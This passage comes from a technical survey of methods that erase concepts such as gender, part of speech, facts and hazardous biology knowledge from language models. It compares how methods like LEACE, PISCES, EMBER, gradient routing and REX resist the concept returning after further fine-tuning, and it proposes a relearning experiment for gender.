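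Erasing one concept can also damage another when their labels do not correlate, if the model represents the two along similar directions. Suppose factually gendered words such as "sister" shift activations along one direction, and stereotypically gendered words such as "nurse" shift them along another, at an angle $\theta$ to the first. An orthogonal projection that deletes the first direction also removes $\cos^2\theta$ of the squared length of the second, or 64% if $\cos\theta$ is 0.8. An eraser fitted to stereotypes would likewise weaken factual gender. Veloso and Schütze cite earlier work that used probes to remove the stereotypical signal and keep the factual one, which is easier when the two directions are closer to perpendicular.

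### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

The most detailed measurements of how linear erasure affects language models come from removing part-of-speech information. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed it from every layer of seven models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). They also tested SAL, an older linear method, and deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The last column shows the result of predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

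| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

For a five-byte word, the rise from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte in LLaMA-7B is like going from choosing among 11 equally likely words to choosing among 400. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech.

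Some of this rise would occur even with a perfect edit. Predicting which words can come next requires distinguishing nouns from verbs, so a model that can't do this will predict text badly. The rest of the rise is collateral damage, but the total doesn't show how large each part is.

The comparison with SAL shows that collateral damage can be large. At the first layer, SAL removes the same linear information as LEACE because it deletes the same directions. But SAL doesn't account for the correlations between coordinates that later layers were trained on, and the resulting mismatch propagates through the model. The extra 1.5 bits in LLaMA-7B are therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on part of speech. As Belrose and colleagues point out, an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated that dependence.

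LEACE does not avoid the problem entirely. Scrubbed Pythia-6.9B had a higher loss than predicting from frequency alone, at 3.57 bits against 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information cannot explain that, since a model that had lost all information about the context could still predict from frequency. At least 0.9 bits of the loss must come from later layers processing the edited activations incorrectly.

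The random-direction control is also weak. In LLaMA-7B, about 17 random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.4% of the variance in the activations, whereas the directions that distinguish parts of speech probably contain much more. A stricter control would delete unrelated directions that contain as much variance as the part-of-speech directions.

### Language modelling after gender is scrubbed

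*LEACE* reports no such experiment for gender. Belrose and colleagues erased gender only from BERT's last layer, where the erasure could disrupt only the profession classifier. They call for tests that scrub concepts much narrower than part of speech and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Chintam and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to remove gender from every token.

The unavoidable loss in text prediction should be tiny. Suppose 2% of tokens are gendered words, and a model without gender loses one bit on each because it can only guess between "she" and "he". At four bytes per token, that adds 0.005 bits per byte, compared with the 1.04 added by removing part of speech from LLaMA-7B. An increase much larger than 0.005 would clearly indicate collateral damage. But a model could lose the ability to call a sister "she" with almost no change in this measure, so anyone editing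 a model would also need a test of factual gender such as GKnow.

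## Whether the concept returns after further training

Developers usually train a language model further, whether to fine-tune it for a task, adapt it to a company's documents or teach it to follow instructions. This training changes the weights that an edit depended on. An edit that removes the concept of gender is of limited use if later training brings the concept back.

### Three tests of recovery

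Researchers use three different tests to judge whether a model has "recovered" a concept. In the first, they train a new probe on the edited activations. The model itself does not change, so a successful probe shows only that the edit left information behind, as nonlinear gender probes showed after LEACE. In the second, they refit a classifier on top of the edited model. This brought back much of the gender gap after LEACE but not after SHIFT, with the language model frozen in both cases. In the third, they train the model's own weights, which can rebuild a concept even if the edit removed it completely.

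A concept that returns after further training may have remained in the weights, or the model may have relearned it from the new data. For isolated facts, researchers can distinguish these cases by retraining the model on half of the erased facts and testing it on the other half. For example, one athlete's sport reveals almost nothing about another's, so if the model's answers also improve for athletes missing from the retraining data, the weights must have retained some information about those athletes.

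Gender does not divide into independent parts this way. A model that relearns to use "she" for a sister will probably also use it for an aunt, whether or not anything about aunts survived the edit. A better measure for such a concept is how much training the edited model needs to regain it, compared with how much a model that never learned it needs to acquire it.

### What an edit leaves for training to work with

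Suppose someone puts a LEACE eraser at one layer and keeps it there while training the model. The eraser maps $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, the layers below receive $\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{g}$. Since $\mathbf{P}$ sends the line between the class means, $\mathbf{s}$, to zero,

$$\mathbf{s}^\top(\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{g}) = (\mathbf{P}\mathbf{s})^\top\mathbf{g} = 0.$$

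The gradient therefore never pushes women's and men's activations further apart along $\mathbf{s}$, but it can push them apart in other directions. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. Suppose a later layer treats the first output coordinate as evidence for "she". The loss then falls if that coordinate rises on text about women or drops on text about men. Multiplying $(1, 0)$ by $\mathbf{P}^\top$ gives $(0, 1)$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ raises $x_2$ by $\eta$ for women and lowers it by $\eta$ for men, to the extent that the weights in earlier layers can produce this change. The means at the eraser's output then differ by $2\eta$ in both coordinates, and a linear probe can detect gender again after a single step.

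Refitting the eraser as training proceeds would prevent this kind of recovery, but not every kind. Attention heads in later layers can learn to copy gender information from other tokens, where it was not erased. Later layers can also learn to use the nonlinear gender information that LEACE and R-LACE leave behind, which *TaCo* (2023) also detected.

An ablation applied while the model runs, as in SHIFT, does not change the language model's weights, so deleting the extra code restores the original model. If the ablation stays in place during further training, the lower layers still compute gender, and later layers can learn to get it from the SAE's reconstruction error or from features outside the circuit.

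Editing the weights leaves no extra code to delete, but gradient steps can reverse the edit. How quickly they do so depends on which weights the editor changed. A neuron with input weights $\mathbf{w}$ and output vector $\mathbf{v}$ adds $a\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream, where $a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x})$ is its strength. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the gradient of the loss at the residual stream, then

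$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}} = a\,\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = \sigma'(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{v}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta})\,\mathbf{x}.$$

If a neuron fires only on text about women, setting its output weights $\mathbf{v}$ to zero stops it from affecting the output. It still fires on such text, so its activation $a$ is positive there and the first gradient step starts to rebuild $\mathbf{v}$. If the input weights $\mathbf{w}$ are also set to zero, $a$ is zero for the usual choices of the activation function $\sigma$. The gradients for $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are then both zero, so further training cannot restore this neuron, although other neurons can learn the same function.

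### Editing where the model looks up a fact

The best test of how the choice of components affects relearning is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). Guo, Syed and colleagues used facts about which sports athletes play to compare two ways of choosing what to edit in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In the first, they used causal tracing or attribution patching to pick the components with the largest effect on the output. In the second, they looked for where the model looks up the fact. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, then chose the blocks of neurons in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

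The researchers fine-tuned the chosen components, rather than ablating them, so that the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They also trained on other facts and general text to limit side effects. Every method could change the same number of weights. They then retrained each edited model on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half.

Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when the edit targeted components chosen for their effect on the output, compared with about 20% when it targeted the lookup layers. Probes help explain the difference. After the output-based edits, probes in the early layers still identified the correct sport almost perfectly. The edit had mostly changed the later step that turns this information into an answer, so retraining only had to repair that step. The lookup edits also held up better when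 the questions became multiple choice, where the edited models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than with any other method.

The relearning result comes from one narrow test. Guo and colleagues also edited every athlete in a sport at once, but retraining on half of the basketball players restored the rest under every method, because the answer was the same for all of them. On CounterFact, a broader set of facts, the model relearned nothing under any method, so the results could not distinguish the methods. The remaining test had only three possible sports, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% is an accuracy, it is worse than guessing, and the low score may partly reflect how firmly the model learned the wrong sport rather than how completely it lost the right one.

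The result nevertheless counts against the common practice of choosing which components to edit by their effect on the output. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing did not identify the best layers to rewrite, and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (ICML 2025) suggests a reason: a component can strongly affect the answer without being the source of the information. SHIFT also ranks features by their effect on the output. It is less exposed to this problem than an edit confined to late layers, because its circuit for naming occupations included features at the embedding, but nobody has run the same relearning test on it.

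### Removing features from the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) makes a feature edit permanent with a method called PISCES, which applies an SAE to the weights instead of the activations. A block of neurons outputs a weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors, so an SAE trained on the block's outputs can also break each neuron's vector into features.

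PISCES first looks for features that promote or suppress words related to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and a person checks the list. It then finds the output vectors in which these features are strong. In each one, it sets the feature to a negative value, rebuilds the vector and writes it back into the model. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because every reconstruction adds a small error.

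The tests covered eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium. To measure relearning, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept after taking out any passage that answered a test question. The published paper reports that PISCES cut accuracy on the concept to as little as 7.7% of its original level, and that it beat other methods by up to 31% on specificity and up to 41% on robustness to relearning. An earlier preprint puts the last figure at 38% and gives these results, all as percentages of the unedited model's score:

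| Model and method | Concept, after edit | Similar topics, after edit | Concept, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
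| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

MEMIT rewrites individual facts in the weights, and ELM trains a small add-on that changes the model's output probabilities. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes the model to move its activations on unwanted text towards a random vector while keeping those on other text close to their original values.

On Llama, RMU and PISCES perform almost equally well until the relearning test, when the model edited with RMU regains nearly everything it had lost. On Gemma, MEMIT resists relearning as well as PISCES does, but it destroys most of the model's knowledge of similar topics. PISCES does best overall, though the edited models still regain 37 points on Gemma and 58 on Llama after training on text that does not contain the answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived the edit. One likely reason is that PISCES changes only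 the neurons' output vectors and leaves their input weights untouched. The neurons therefore still fire on text about Harry Potter, and the gradient can start rebuilding the output vectors immediately.

The quality of the SAE matters too. PISCES worked best on concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and worst on those without, such as uranium. Across the eleven concepts, accuracy after the edit tended to be lower when the features matched the concept better (correlation −0.72).

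### The concept in the token embeddings

PISCES edits only the blocks of neurons, but a model also stores information in its token embeddings. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, test whether this helps erased concepts to return. Their method, EMBER, looks for directions that the embeddings of related tokens share. It writes each token's embedding $\mathbf{u}$ as a sum of shared directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ with coefficients $c_j$, most of them zero, plus an error. It then subtracts the directions that belong to the concept, whose indices form the set $K$:

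$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{u} - \delta \sum_{j \in K} c_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

A direction belongs to the concept if its coefficients are much larger for tokens found only in text about the concept than for tokens found only in other text, and a language model also classifies the tokens as fitting the concept. With $\delta = 1$, EMBER removes exactly the part these directions account for, but larger values of $\delta$ often worked better.

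Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with RMU and with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress the concept's SAE features. They then repeated the edits with EMBER added. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy after retraining on a small amount of text about the concept. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Gemma, alone | Gemma, with EMBER | Llama, alone | Llama, with EMBER |
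|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56% | 47% | 70% | 47% |
| CRISP | 55% | 42% | 76% | 52% |
| Unedited model | 73% | – | 84% | – |

RMU on Llama gives the cleanest comparison, because accuracy straight after the edit was about the same with EMBER (22.2%) as without it (22.8%). Retraining then added 47 points without EMBER and 25 with it, so editing the embeddings roughly halved what the model regained. Suslik and colleagues also combined EMBER with a method that removes directions from the blocks of neurons without fine-tuning. With that combination, each model regained only 6 points. Llama ended at 35%. Gemma ended at about 44%, slightly worse than with CRISP and EMBER, because more of the concept had survived the original edit.

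The main comparison leaves out PISCES because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. Suslik and colleagues say it targets what a model generates in open-ended answers. This resembles the Gemma 3 edit that stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it. The relearning figures for PISCES come from open-ended questions, so they may understate how much knowledge the model retains.

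EMBER changed at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. The edits mostly damaged words with little meaning outside the concept. After an edit that removed Harry Potter, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry. After an edit that removed Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film.

### Confining a concept to chosen weights during training

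All these edits have to find a concept in a model that has already spread it around. The alternative is to decide in advance where the model will store it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking gradients. During training, they replace an activation $\mathbf{a}$ with

$$\mathbf{m} \odot \mathbf{a} + (1 - \mathbf{m}) \odot \mathrm{stop}(\mathbf{a}),$$

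where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but lets no gradient through. The mask $\mathbf{m}$ depends on the data. For text about the concept, it is 1 only at the chosen neurons, so learning from that text changes mainly the weights around them. Deleting the neurons after training should then remove the concept.

The first relearning results were mixed. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and used gradient routing to try to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When every such story was labelled, the deletion resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, after correcting for general damage to the model. Training from scratch without those stories worked best. When some of the stories had no label, gradient routing did better than training without the labelled ones. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, loss after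 brief retraining was still 0.18 higher on virology text, compared with 0.03 higher on general text.

Removal lasted longer with later versions. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduce SGTM, which blocks updates to the weights directly. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted those parts, the model needed 350 fine-tuning steps on a mixture of biology and other articles to match an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same number, while a model treated with RMU needed only 50. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge during training by about 6%.

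In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, giving each subject its own small module. After they removed a module, brief fine-tuning restored about as little knowledge of the subject as it did in models trained on filtered data. But brief fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. They do not know whether instruction tuning would weaken the separation between subjects.

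These methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them through further training, removes them, and then applies RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remains. The table shows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

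| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, which are then cut out | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The fine-tuning data had no life-science section, yet RMU's model regained nearly all of its lost accuracy. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and training on other subjects was enough to restore access to it. REX's best result depends on keeping the extra experts in place to absorb what the model relearns, and only the developer can do that. The third row, where accuracy rose by 31 points, represents the case of someone who downloads the public model and fine-tunes it.

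### What carries over to gender

These relearning experiments cover athletes, Harry Potter, biology and other topics that a person can avoid when choosing text for fine-tuning. None of them covers gender, which is almost impossible to avoid. If 2% of tokens are gendered words, a million tokens of ordinary text contain 20,000 of them, but probably very few mentions of Hogwarts. Even if an edit removed gender completely, a model fine-tuned on ordinary text would start to relearn it.

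Some of the gender knowledge that further training might restore would be welcome, such as the ability to call a sister "she", but stereotypes might return too. A useful relearning test for gender would need to track the two separately, for example with GKnow.

The more durable edits are also harder to apply to gender. For athletes, editing the layers where the model looks up the sport helped, whereas the gender of a word like "she" is already in the token embedding. EMBER can edit embeddings, but it did the most damage to tokens whose meaning was closely tied to the concept. These would include gendered pronouns, which are among the most common words in English. First names would add thousands more such tokens.

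Gradient routing has an advantage here because it does not need a label for every clue to gender. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Routing "she" might similarly capture "her" and "Mrs", but it might also capture both "sister" and "nurse". Deleting the chosen weights would then remove factual gender along with stereotypical gender.

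No published study appears to have removed gender with LEACE or a circuit edit and then trained the edited model's weights further. *LEACE* tested a frozen BERT, and SHIFT's retraining changed only the classifier. Chintam and colleagues measured bias immediately after fine-tuning their selected heads, not after later training.

Three other studies come close to testing whether a removed concept returns. *FineDeb* (2023) debiases the main part of a language model, then trains its output layer on news articles. It acknowledges that this may reintroduce some bias from the articles, but the debiased part was frozen, so this amounts to refitting a classifier. *Gender-tuning* (2023) includes a control in which BERT was trained on ordinary classification tasks, using sentences with 5% of their tokens randomly replaced. Gender bias grew significantly on two of the datasets, but the model had not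 been debiased first, so the result shows only that training for an unrelated task can increase bias. Ravfogel and colleagues tested versions of BERT that had been fine-tuned against an adversary trained to predict gender, and found that gender was as easy to predict as before. There is little reason to expect ordinary training to keep gender hidden when even training designed to hide it can fail.

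The missing experiment would take little compute on a small open model. After each kind of edit, researchers could fine-tune one copy on ordinary prose and another on text with almost no gendered words, such as computer code, and fine-tune the unedited model in the same way for comparison. If gender came back after training on code, the edit had probably only hidden it. If it came back only after training on prose, the model could have relearned it from the text, so how quickly it returned would be more informative than whether it returned.
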